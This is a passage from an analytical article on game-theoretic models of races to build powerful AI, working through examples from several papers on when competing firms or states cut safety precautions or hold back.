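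Since the teams all have the same information, we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level s. Each team then wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε.

The cut raises the team's score by ε, so the team now also wins when its capability is below its strongest rival's by less than ε. Capabilities are spread evenly over a range of length μ, so this happens with probability ε/μ. The team's average payoff is s if it wins and (1 − e)s if it loses to a rival with the same safety, so each extra win adds es. The gain from the cut is therefore εes/μ.

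The cut also lowers by ε the probability that the team's AI works. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n.

At an equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so es/μ = 1/n, and

s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, the cut does not pay even at full safety, and every team chooses s = 1.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 1. If both are fully safe, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to s while the other stays at 1, it wins with probability 1 − s²/2 and expects s(1 − s²/2). This is highest when s is about 0.82, where the team wins two races in three and expects 0.544, while its rival expects 0.333. If each team can choose only full safety or a safety of 0.8, the payoffs are as follows, with team A's first:

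| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.32, 0.544 |
| A chooses 0.8 | 0.544, 0.32 | 0.4, 0.4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the teams will not stop at 0.8, because they can also choose safety levels in between or below. The best response to a rival at 0.82 is 0.70, to 0.70 it is 0.62, and to 0.62 it is 0.57. The steps get smaller as they approach the equilibrium at 0.5, where a disaster happens half the time and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what each would get if both chose full safety.

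A team facing a fully safe rival would not cut its safety level straight from 1 to 0.5, because its payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.44. If 1 and 0.5 were the only levels available, the game would be a stag hunt, and two fully safe teams would stay safe. Full safety breaks down because a small cut raises a team's payoff, and each cut makes another one worthwhile.

With five teams, the formula gives s = 0.2. The chance of disaster is then 80%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.04, compared with 0.2 if all were fully safe. Halving enmity makes the race safer. Two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 1 both choose full safety, because beating the rival is worth only half as much.

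### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weak teams cut more than strong ones. A weak team seldom wins, so it risks little by making its rare victories more dangerous. Write x for a team's capability. In the equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues found, its safety is

s = x/(en − e + 1),

or 1 if that is smaller. To see where this comes from in the example with two teams, suppose both choose half their capability. Their scores then lie between 0 and 0.5 instead of being spread over a range of length 1, so a cut of ε overtakes a rival twice as often as before. It raises the chance of winning by 2ε, and a win is worth s, so the gain is 2εs. The loss is ε times the chance of winning anyway, which is x. The two are equal when s = x/2.

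Even the strongest possible team now chooses a safety level of 1/2, the level every team chose without information, and all the others choose less. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3, and the risk of disaster rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

When all capabilities are public, safety depends on the gap between the two strongest teams, Δ. At e = 1 the second team gets nothing if it loses, so it is willing to drop all its precautions. The leader's safety level then can't exceed its lead, so with a lead of 0.1 it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the probability of disaster is 0.9. With lower enmity the second team has more to lose from a disaster, so the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Two capabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average, so at e = 1 the average risk of disaster is again 2/3.

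These are the general formulas for the risk.

| What a team knows | Risk when μ is low | Risk when μ is high |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(en), for μ below en | 0 |
| Its own capability | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], for μ below en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Every capability | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)], for μ below e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

Ignorance of capabilities is never worse than private or public knowledge of them. In the two-team example, each team expects 0.25 in ignorance and only 0.167 with either kind of knowledge. But each team would rather know its own capability, so finding it out can be part of the race. A team that secretly learned its capability while its rival kept choosing a safety level of 0.5 could take more care when strong and less when weak, and would expect 0.27.

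Whether it is safer for capabilities to be private or public depends on enmity and on μ, as these risks for two teams show.

| Enmity e | μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

At maximal enmity, private information is safer than public information only when μ exceeds 1. Up to that point, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the same risk for both, although they write that private information is safer. At e = 0.5, public information is safer until μ reaches about 1.67. Private information is dangerous only when the winner is weak, which requires all the teams to be weak at once. As capability matters more, the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ. Public information is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, however strong they are,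 and the chance of that falls only in proportion to 1/μ.

### What would lower the risk

Armstrong and colleagues see little hope of controlling what the teams know, but suggest encouraging the teams to share information where enmity and μ are low and to keep it secret where either is high. They admit that secrecy could prevent the teams from building the trust needed for an agreement.

Reducing enmity lowers the risk in all three cases. Armstrong and colleagues propose joint projects, shared discoveries and agreements on common aims. These could also let the teams leave the equilibrium together. Funders could raise μ by directing research towards approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks.

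Encouraging teams to merge usually lowers the risk too, except when teams have private information and μ is high. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56 per cent with two teams and 72 per cent with five. At μ = 4 it is 4.7 per cent with two and 4.0 per cent with five, because the best of five teams is more likely to be strong than the better of two, and strong teams take more care.

### Which assumptions matter

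According to the report's abstract, each team in the equilibrium takes "the correct amount of safety precautions", which is correct in the sense that it is the team's best response to what the others do. In the first example this amount is 0.5, and both teams would be better off at 1. The abstract of the journal version (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) adds that the results point to ways of making AI safer if the results hold in more realistic models. Nobody has measured μ or e for a real race, so the percentages above illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate the danger.

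In the model, each team chooses its safety level once, without seeing what the others have chosen. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams reaching the equilibrium step by step, each cutting safety a little in response to the others. But teams that can see one another's cuts can also threaten to respond to them, which changes the game. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, models two firms that can change speed at any moment or pause altogether.

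Precautions in the model only slow a team down. A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* objected that an AI has to be safe in some respects to be effective. Suppose that, in the example with two teams, safety up to 0.6 raises a team's score by making its AI work better, and only safety beyond that lowers the score. No team would then go below 0.6, and the risk of disaster would be 40 per cent instead of 50. A company with a reputation for accidents may also lose customers, which would have a similar effect. The teams would still race in both cases, since each would still give up the precautions that slow it down.

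The treatment of disaster makes a bigger difference. At e = 1, a team is as badly off when a rival succeeds as when an AI disaster destroys everything of value, so a team that expects to lose has no reason to fear a disaster. Suppose instead that a disaster is worth −D to every team, and losing at e = 1 is still worth 0. An extra win is worth as much as before, because every team suffers the disaster whoever causes it. But each bit of safety that the winner gives up now costs it 1 + D instead of 1. The equilibrium without information becomes

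s = μ(1 + D)/(en).

With two teams and e = μ = 1, a D of 0.5 raises safety from 0.5 to 0.75, and a D of 1 brings full safety. With five teams, full safety requires a D of 4. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the same argument. It assigns a separate cost to losing control of a superintelligent AI, so a country may fear a disaster more than it wants a risky victory.

The model does not include payoffs for people outside the race, so the teams would still choose a safety level of 0.5 even if a disaster harmed the rest of the world a thousand times as much as it harmed them. Outsiders would want full safety, and so would the teams if they could choose together. They agree partly because the model assumes that some team always builds the AI and that the date does not matter. If a powerful AI brought cures for diseases, outsiders would lose something by waiting for a safer one, as they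 do when a patent race slows down, and the best level of safety might be below 1.

### When luck helps decide the winner

In the original model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They consider two states developing a dangerous military technology, and write m for the decisiveness of the race, which measures how much a lead counts. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

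eᵐᵏ¹/(eᵐᵏ¹ + eᵐᵏ²),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 99 per cent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the original model returns.

Luck makes the race safer because a small cut in safety then adds little to a team's chance of winning. Under this rule, in the example with two teams, no information and e = μ = 1, both teams choose full safety if m is 2 or less. At m = 6 they choose a safety level of about 0.65, and as m rises further their safety falls towards 0.5.

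Luck also affects whether public or private knowledge of capabilities is safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is safer unless the race is highly decisive. In one of their simulations, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes the safer of the two when m falls below 6. Public knowledge is dangerous because states that know they are level cut safety to gain a tiny lead. When a tiny lead no longer guarantees victory, they have much less reason to do this, so they quickly become more careful as m falls. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly.

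Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. States may run dangerous tests during the race, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the space race. If the winner's safety counts for a share γ of the total and the loser's for the rest, each team in the two-team example without information chooses a safety level of γ/2. When both count equally, each team chooses 0.25 and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Each team takes fewer precautions because it receives only part of their benefit, as with any externality.

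Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of decisiveness with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was possible, and the United States spent heavily to build one first. It went ahead with the first test, Trinity, although some of its scientists still worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller had raised this fear earlier, and the team's calculations had shown it to be improbable. The example fits the model, but the United States also entered the Second World War in December 1941, so enmity and decisiveness rose together and we can't tell from this case which of them made the difference.

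To illustrate the role of information, Emery-Xu and colleagues compare two races of the late 1950s. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the Americans could see that a close rival was ahead, and President Eisenhower gave their own delayed satellite programme a higher priority. In the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev only boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Americans could not check this, believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. These cases show states speeding up, but not how much safety they gave up to do so. Much of the missile race also consisted of making more of an existing weapon, which Emery-Xu and colleagues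 distinguish from a race for a new technology.

### When every company would rather not be racing

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, replace the states with companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Spending on speed raises a company's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays AGI. Unlike in Armstrong's model, the pace of the race can change as well as its danger. If the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry spends more on speed in total, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

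They also find that when the number of companies exceeds a critical level, the companies race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Below that level, each company expects to benefit from reaching AGI. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

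The same thing happens in Armstrong's model if a disaster is worse than losing to a rival. Let e = μ = 1 and D = 0.5, so that a disaster has a payoff of −0.5, and count a world without the AI as 0, the same as losing to a rival. Two teams without information choose a safety of 0.75, and each expects a payoff of 0.25. Three teams choose 0.5, and each expects −0.083, so all three would prefer that nobody built the AI. But a team that drops out expects −0.125 even if the other two raise their safety to 0.75, because a disaster still happens a quarter of the time and the team can no longer win.

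The critical number also affects what a limit on resources would do. Giving each company more computing power or money always brings AGI sooner. According to UChicago Harris, it can also make AGI safer when there are few companies, because they can put more into both speed and safety, so a cap on computing power could make AGI less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A government project that puts safety before speed could also lead private companies to take more care.

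The effect of extra competitors depends on how a model represents danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete by engaging in an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more reduces recklessness. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium, and everyone then chooses the same level.

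Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can gain by committing to caution, because its rivals then slow down too. In the first two-team example, without the extra loss from disaster, suppose team A can publicly bind itself to full safety before team B chooses. B's best response is then a safety level of 0.82 instead of 0.5. A loses two races in three, but its expected payoff is 0.333, compared with 0.25 at the equilibrium. B's expected payoff is 0.544, and the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 12 per cent. This works only if A cannot undo the commitment. Once B has chosen 0.82, A would do better to cut its own safety to 0.70, for an expected payoff of 0.43, and if B foresees this, it will not believe A's promise.

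## Models in which holding back can also be an equilibrium

Unlike the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, real companies and governments can watch their rivals and change course. Several recent models allow for this, or treat a disaster as worse than losing the race. In most of them, racing is still an equilibrium under a wide range of conditions, but not the only one.

### Two firms that can change speed at any moment

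In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total progress it has made. Safety, the level of capability that people know how to handle, advances at a fixed rate g, which is less than 1. While the leading firm's capability is at or below the safety level, there is no risk of disaster. Once it is above, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the gap widens.

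Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit at a smaller rate β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r. In this model, holding back means pacing, in which both firms advance at exactly the speed of safety and run no risk.

Fudenberg and Koh use two refinements of Nash equilibrium. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the current level of safety, and neither firm could gain by changing its plan, whatever those levels are. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, plans can depend on everything that has happened so far, and neither firm could gain by changing its plan, whatever has happened. Both refinements rule out threats that a firm would not want to carry out.

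Suppose that g = 0.5, α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and r = 0.2, with time in years. Whenever the leader is ahead of safety, disaster strikes at a constant rate of 0.08 a year, which is a chance of about 8 per cent in any one year. The firms start level with each other and with safety. If both pace, each firm's profit grows by 0.05 a year, so its value, in multiples of the starting yearly profit, is

1/(0.2 − 0.05) = 6.67.

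If both race, profit grows by 0.1 a year, but the hazard acts like an extra discount, and the value is

1/(0.2 − 0.1 + 0.08) = 5.56.

Disaster then comes sooner or later, after 12.5 years on average. Both firms would rather pace.

If each firm had to pick one speed and keep it for ever, they would still race. The table gives firm 1's payoff first.

| | Firm 2 paces | Firm 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 paces | 6.67, 6.67 | 3.03, 12.5 |
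| Firm 1 races | 12.5, 3.03 | 5.56, 5.56 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. However, a firm earns the 12.5 only if its rival doesn't respond as it pulls ahead, and in the model the rival can respond at once. Fudenberg and Koh study a strategy in which a firm that is behind always races until it catches up, and firms pace when they are level with each other and with safety. If firm 1 speeds up, firm 2 does too, so firm 1 never gets a lead and earns 5.56 instead of 6.67. Neither firm therefore gains by racing first. Quick reactions also supported cooperation in the laboratory games where players could switch moves at any moment.

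### Why racing remains an equilibrium

Now suppose firm 2 will race whatever happens. If the firms are level, firm 1 would lose profit by slowing down and gain no safety, because firm 2 would push the frontier ahead anyway.

The harder case is a firm with a small lead, since its own speed determines the danger. By dropping from speed 1 to 0.5, it could stay level with safety for a while and avoid a hazard of 0.08 a year. But each year at the lower speed would leave it with half a unit less capability, which would lower its later profits by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, or 15 per cent. This loss is larger than the hazard avoided, so the firm races too. If both firms slow down, each still gives up the 0.15 but gets back 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 because its rival is also slower. The net loss is then 0.05, which is less than the 0.08 hazard they avoid.

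These two costs are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem. With a constant hazard, the lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.05 and the upper is (1 − g)α = 0.15. The example's hazard of 0.08 lies between them, so racing and pacing are both equilibria.

| Yearly hazard | Each firm's payoff if both race | Each firm's payoff if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7.14 | 6.67 | Only racing |
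| 0.08 | 5.56 | 6.67 | Both |
| 0.20 | 3.33 | 6.67 | Only pacing |

In the first row both firms earn more by racing, but other people may be worse off. A hazard of 0.04 brings a disaster after 25 years on average, and the model counts only the profits that the two firms would lose in it. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the losses to society would pace more readily. In this model, firms are therefore certain to race when the hazard is lowest, even though a disaster could do outsiders just as much harm as it would at a higher hazard.

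In the middle row, too, the firms could do better for themselves than by pacing. In the prisoner's dilemma table, the two payoffs total 15.5 when one firm races and the other paces, compared with 13.3 when both pace. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with payoffs like these, there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing ahead of safety and both earn more than by pacing. An agreement that suits both firms could therefore still include some risk of disaster.

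Faster safety research makes pacing easier to support as an equilibrium, because a firm that slows to the speed of safety research gives up less speed. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.08. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows as firms get further ahead of safety research, racing can remain an equilibrium even when that research advances almost as fast as a racing firm, since the firms then never get far ahead of it.

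### When it is too late to pause

The firms can also wait too long to stop racing. Suppose they are level with each other but ahead of safety. Before they can pace safely, they have to pause until safety catches up, and during the pause their profits stand still while the danger continues. With the numbers above, a joint pause is worth more than racing on only if it lasts less than about 19 months. Racing firms move away from safety at half a unit a year, and safety catches up at the same speed during a pause, so the pause has to last as long as the race did. Once they have raced for more than about 19 months, both firms would do better to race for ever than to pause together.

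A large lead causes a similar difficulty. A leader that is level with safety can pace while its rival catches up, and then both pace. In the example, the leader accepts this only if its lead is worth less than about 13 months of racing. With a larger lead, it would wait more than two years for a reward it shares with its rival, so it prefers to race and stay in front.

These results assume that everyone knows where the safety line is and how likely a disaster is beyond it. They also assume that safety advances at a steady rate whatever the firms do, although in practice AI companies do much of the safety research.

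### Hidden progress

AI companies build systems months before they release them, and rivals see only the released systems. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between when a firm develops a capability and when it becomes public. A firm that starts racing in secret now has L years before its rival notices. In that time it builds a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can never close once both firms are racing at full speed.

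In the example, secret racing is worth

12.5 − 6.94 × e^(−0.08L),

where e is again the mathematical constant. With no lag this is 5.56, the payoff when both race from the start. With a lag of one year it is 6.09, still less than the 6.67 from pacing. With a lag of three years it is 7.04, so a firm that expected its rival to pace would start racing secretly, and the rival would expect that. Pacing can be an equilibrium only if the lag is no more than about 2.2 years. Joint racing is a Nash equilibrium at any lag.

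Firms could therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies, such as staff from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI. The calculation assumes that a system can't cause a disaster until its maker releases it. If unreleased systems are dangerous too, secrecy also hides that danger.

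In a companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that cannot resume development once they stop. The danger comes from developing the technology and ends when development ends, so a firm that stops can keep earning from what it has built. When risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, a firm carries on whatever its rival does. When risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival does.

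If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they always solve this problem eventually. At some point the danger is so great that a firm would stop even if its rival's technology were frozen at the present level. A firm that reaches this point knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival will then be facing a competitor that has stopped. So neither goes further. Competition still does some damage before then. In one of the paper's examples, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after 1.9 units of progress, while two competing firms may go as far as 3.5.

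If news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stopped falls behind during the delay while the danger keeps growing. Racing until disaster strikes cannot be an equilibrium if both firms see everything, but it becomes one when the average delay is long enough.

Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. They focus on a case where two firms that trusted each other would stop at once. If each firm thinks its rival is likely to be a fanatic, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If suspicion is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If suspicion is slight, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

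In the moderate case, learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can destroy the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once. A firm that will find out quickly loses little by waiting, so it prefers to stop second. If both firms wait, neither stops. Detection must become even faster to restore the equilibrium. A partial system of mutual inspection might therefore do less good than either side expects.

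### The dispute about states

The argument that a country cannot risk slowing down is usually about the United States and China. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, summarises it as the claim that if "we" don't build AGI, "they" will, which would be worse. The post cites the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner as someone who makes this argument, and disputes the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

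*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, a race is extremely dangerous for the states themselves. A state about to lose might start a war, the winner might lose control of its AI, and the concentration of power might undermine liberal democracy. States that value survival would therefore rather hold back together than race, which makes the situation a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

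In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also write out the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma and then dispute its payoffs. They argue that racing raises several risks because it leaves less time for caution and for society to adapt, that its benefits may be smaller than its supporters think, and that it makes the other side more likely to race.

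Two RAND reports allow for both a prisoner's dilemma and a game in which cooperation can be stable. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, starts with the prisoner's dilemma. According to a summary by the economist David Tan, it finds that cooperation can be stable once the cost of losing control of an AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding the accumulated risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

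Both sides of the dispute agree that a state should race if its rival is racing. They disagree only about what a state should want if its rival is holding back. If it would rather win alone, at some risk of disaster, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it would rather that both held back, the game is a stag hunt. When the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, answered with a common objection, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may be true, but it doesn't settle which game the states are playing, because stopping alone is the worst outcome for a state in both.

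### Two states that can race or pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Edward Roussel and six co-authors, works out when the comparison favors each choice. Two of the seven, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, and Dung is also a co-author, so the preprint comes from one side of the debate. It had not been peer reviewed.

One state, the frontrunner, may have a lead over the other, the laggard. Each chooses once whether to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its superintelligence. The model has four main quantities:

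- The capability gap is the size of the frontrunner's lead.
- The winner's advantage W runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of losing control, which falls on both states. At C = 4, a disaster is four times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty σ measures how much luck affects the result.

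Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state wins 82 per cent of the time, and at C = 4 its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 4), or 0.20. The table gives a state's payoff in each situation at three values of C.

| | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
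| It races, the other pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the other races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma at C = 1 and a stag hunt at C = 4. At C = 10, pausing is the dominant strategy. The game changes type at about C = 1.6 and C = 8.9. Roussel and colleagues call the three cases Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony.

The capability gap produces a fourth equilibrium. Suppose the frontrunner leads by 0.2, a little more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing, so that it wins 88 per cent of the time if both make the same choice. At C = 2 it pauses whatever the laggard does, since it will probably win anyway and does not want to spoil the victory. The laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. Once C passes about 3.6, the laggard pauses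 too.

A lead can therefore help or hurt the chances of both states pausing. At C = 2, two level states could both pause if they trusted each other, but a clear lead makes that impossible. At C = 5, level states still need trust, but a clear lead removes the need for it because the laggard knows the frontrunner will pause anyway. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a leader with a large lead refuses to slow down, because it would have to let its rival catch up before the two could pace together.

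A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, level states can both pause once C is above 0.8, and pausing becomes dominant when C reaches 5.9. More luck has a similar effect, as Emery-Xu and colleagues found in their model. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the two thresholds for C are 0.8 and 2.2.

Some of the numbers are weak. The 15 per cent risk comes from surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The model also uses 15 per cent for the speed a state gains by racing, although racing might add a lot of speed for little danger, or the reverse.

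The assumption about what a pause involves matters more. In the model, somebody safely builds superintelligence even when both states pause, so the two payoffs of 0.5 add up to a full prize. A real moratorium would delay the prize, perhaps for decades. If both states valued a joint pause at 0, each would gain by racing alone until C reached about 5.7, instead of 1.6. States would then have to fear disaster much more for a moratorium to be in their own interest.

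Roussel and colleagues concede that room for a moratorium currently appears limited, but argue that it is growing because people increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. They cite open letters, opinion polls, an American executive order, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the founding of government safety institutes. These examples show growing concern among researchers and the public, but they are weaker evidence about the payoffs of the states that would have to pause. The government actions all date from 2023 and 2024.

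### A disaster that drops out of the calculation

David Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025. Tan argues that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the race.

Two players are close to being able to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, with probability π, gets a system worth V that works as intended. With probability 1 − π it causes a disaster that costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

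leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The follower suffers the same disaster as the leader, so the disaster term is the same in both lines. It cancels when a player compares leading with following, which leaves πV − I. Tan concludes that a player deploys as soon as πV exceeds I, however large D is. He uses the term "suicide region" for cases in which players deploy even though the leader expects a loss.

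Let π = 0.85, V = 100 and I = 10. If D is 1,000, the leader expects 85 − 150 − 10 = −75, and the follower expects −150. Leading is 75 better than following, whatever the value of D. Deployment is worth it for the leader only if V is above 188, but players race to deploy once V is above 12. A larger D raises the first threshold but not the second, so in Tan's model a worse disaster makes self-destructive deployment more common.

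A larger potential disaster can speed up the race if each player trusts its own system more than its rival's. Suppose each player thinks its own system would work with probability 0.85 and its rival's with probability 0.75. With D at 1,000, the advantage of leading rises from 75 to 175, because each player now also wants to keep a rival it considers less careful from deploying. Tan calls this the saviour's trap, and cites the heads of several AI companies who have justified their participation in these terms.

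Tan also expects a "warning shot", an AI accident large enough to frighten everyone but small enough to survive, to do little, because it would raise estimates of D, which has dropped out of the calculation. He proposes changing the payoffs instead. A company could post money that it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, which puts a cost on the leader that the follower does not share. The sum would have to be 2D to remove the whole distortion. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, though smaller sums would still help. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize. At D = 1,000, the follower would need about 48 per cent of it, and an equal split would end the race to be first.

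The algebra is correct, but it compares only leading with following. It leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. Suppose that is worth 0 to both, and that if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first. The same numbers then give a player these payoffs:

| | D = 100 | D = 400 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It deploys, the other waits | 60 | 15 | −75 |
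| It waits, the other deploys | −15 | −60 | −150 |
| Both try to deploy first | 22.5 | −22.5 | −112.5 |

Now the size of the disaster, D, determines which game the players are in. At 100, deploying is dominant and both players gain from it. At 400 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 1,000 it is a stag hunt. Part of Tan's result still holds. If the other player is going to deploy, it is better to deploy first, and by the same margin whatever D is. But a warning shot that raised D from 400 to 1,000 would matter after all, because it would make an agreement to wait worth keeping.

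Tan defends the omission by arguing that the RAND model describes players who can still choose whether to begin a race, whereas his own describes a race already under way, in which a rival accelerates by default. That is an empirical claim, and his own discussion of monitoring weakens it. He writes that if reliable inspection showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, a player would stop worrying about being second and wait until deployment was worth the risk. But he adds that inspection could also cause a sprint near the end, when a player sees that its rival is about to succeed and deploys an unsafe system first.

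### What one side's restraint achieves

The disagreement comes mainly from how total risk changes when one side holds back. We can work out this change for each example above, first assuming that the other side keeps racing.

| Example | Risk if both race | Risk if one holds back |
|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms level | 8% a year | 8% a year |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, states level | 15% | 12% |
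| The same, with the laggard pausing | 15% | 15% |
| The same, with the frontrunner pausing | 15% | 6% |
| Tan | 15% | 15% |

In most of these cases, a state achieves little by holding back alone. Only a state with a clear lead can lower the risk much by itself, and only such a state pauses at a moderate C whatever its rival does. Other states have a reason to hold back only if doing so changes what their rival does.

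In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can avoid the disaster by holding back, because the firms see each other and respond at once. If one firm paces, the other keeps pacing, and if one races, the other races too, so racing carries the 8 per cent risk and pacing carries none. In Roussel's model the states choose at the same time and cannot respond, but if C is high, a state that expects the other to pause does best to pause too. In Tan's model a player that waits hands the lead to its rival, who deploys the same system with the same chance of disaster. Under that assumption, fear of the disaster cannot stop the race.

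The best assumption may depend on the stage of the race. While a system takes years to build and rivals can see roughly how far along it is, each side has time to respond to the other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This assumption becomes less plausible as more progress happens inside companies, where rivals can't see it, and as the time between a breakthrough and its use shrinks. In the last weeks before a decisive system, a player may well be in the position Tan describes, and any earlier agreement would have to hold even then.

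The models also differ in what the player who falls behind gets. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms keep earning as long as there is no disaster, so the one behind still has something to protect. Tan's follower gets nothing even if all goes well. Roussel's loser gets nothing when W is 1, as does the loser in the model of Armstrong and colleagues when enmity is at its maximum.

All of these models leave open how large the hazard or the cost of losing control is, and the two sides may disagree about it. Suppose that in Roussel's model one state believes C is 1 and the other believes it is 4. Racing is the first state's dominant strategy. The second sees a stag hunt and would prefer to pause if its rival did, but it knows the first will race, so it races as well. Inspections would not help, because the first state would race even if it were certain that the second had paused.

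## An AI race played in the laboratory, by people and by language models

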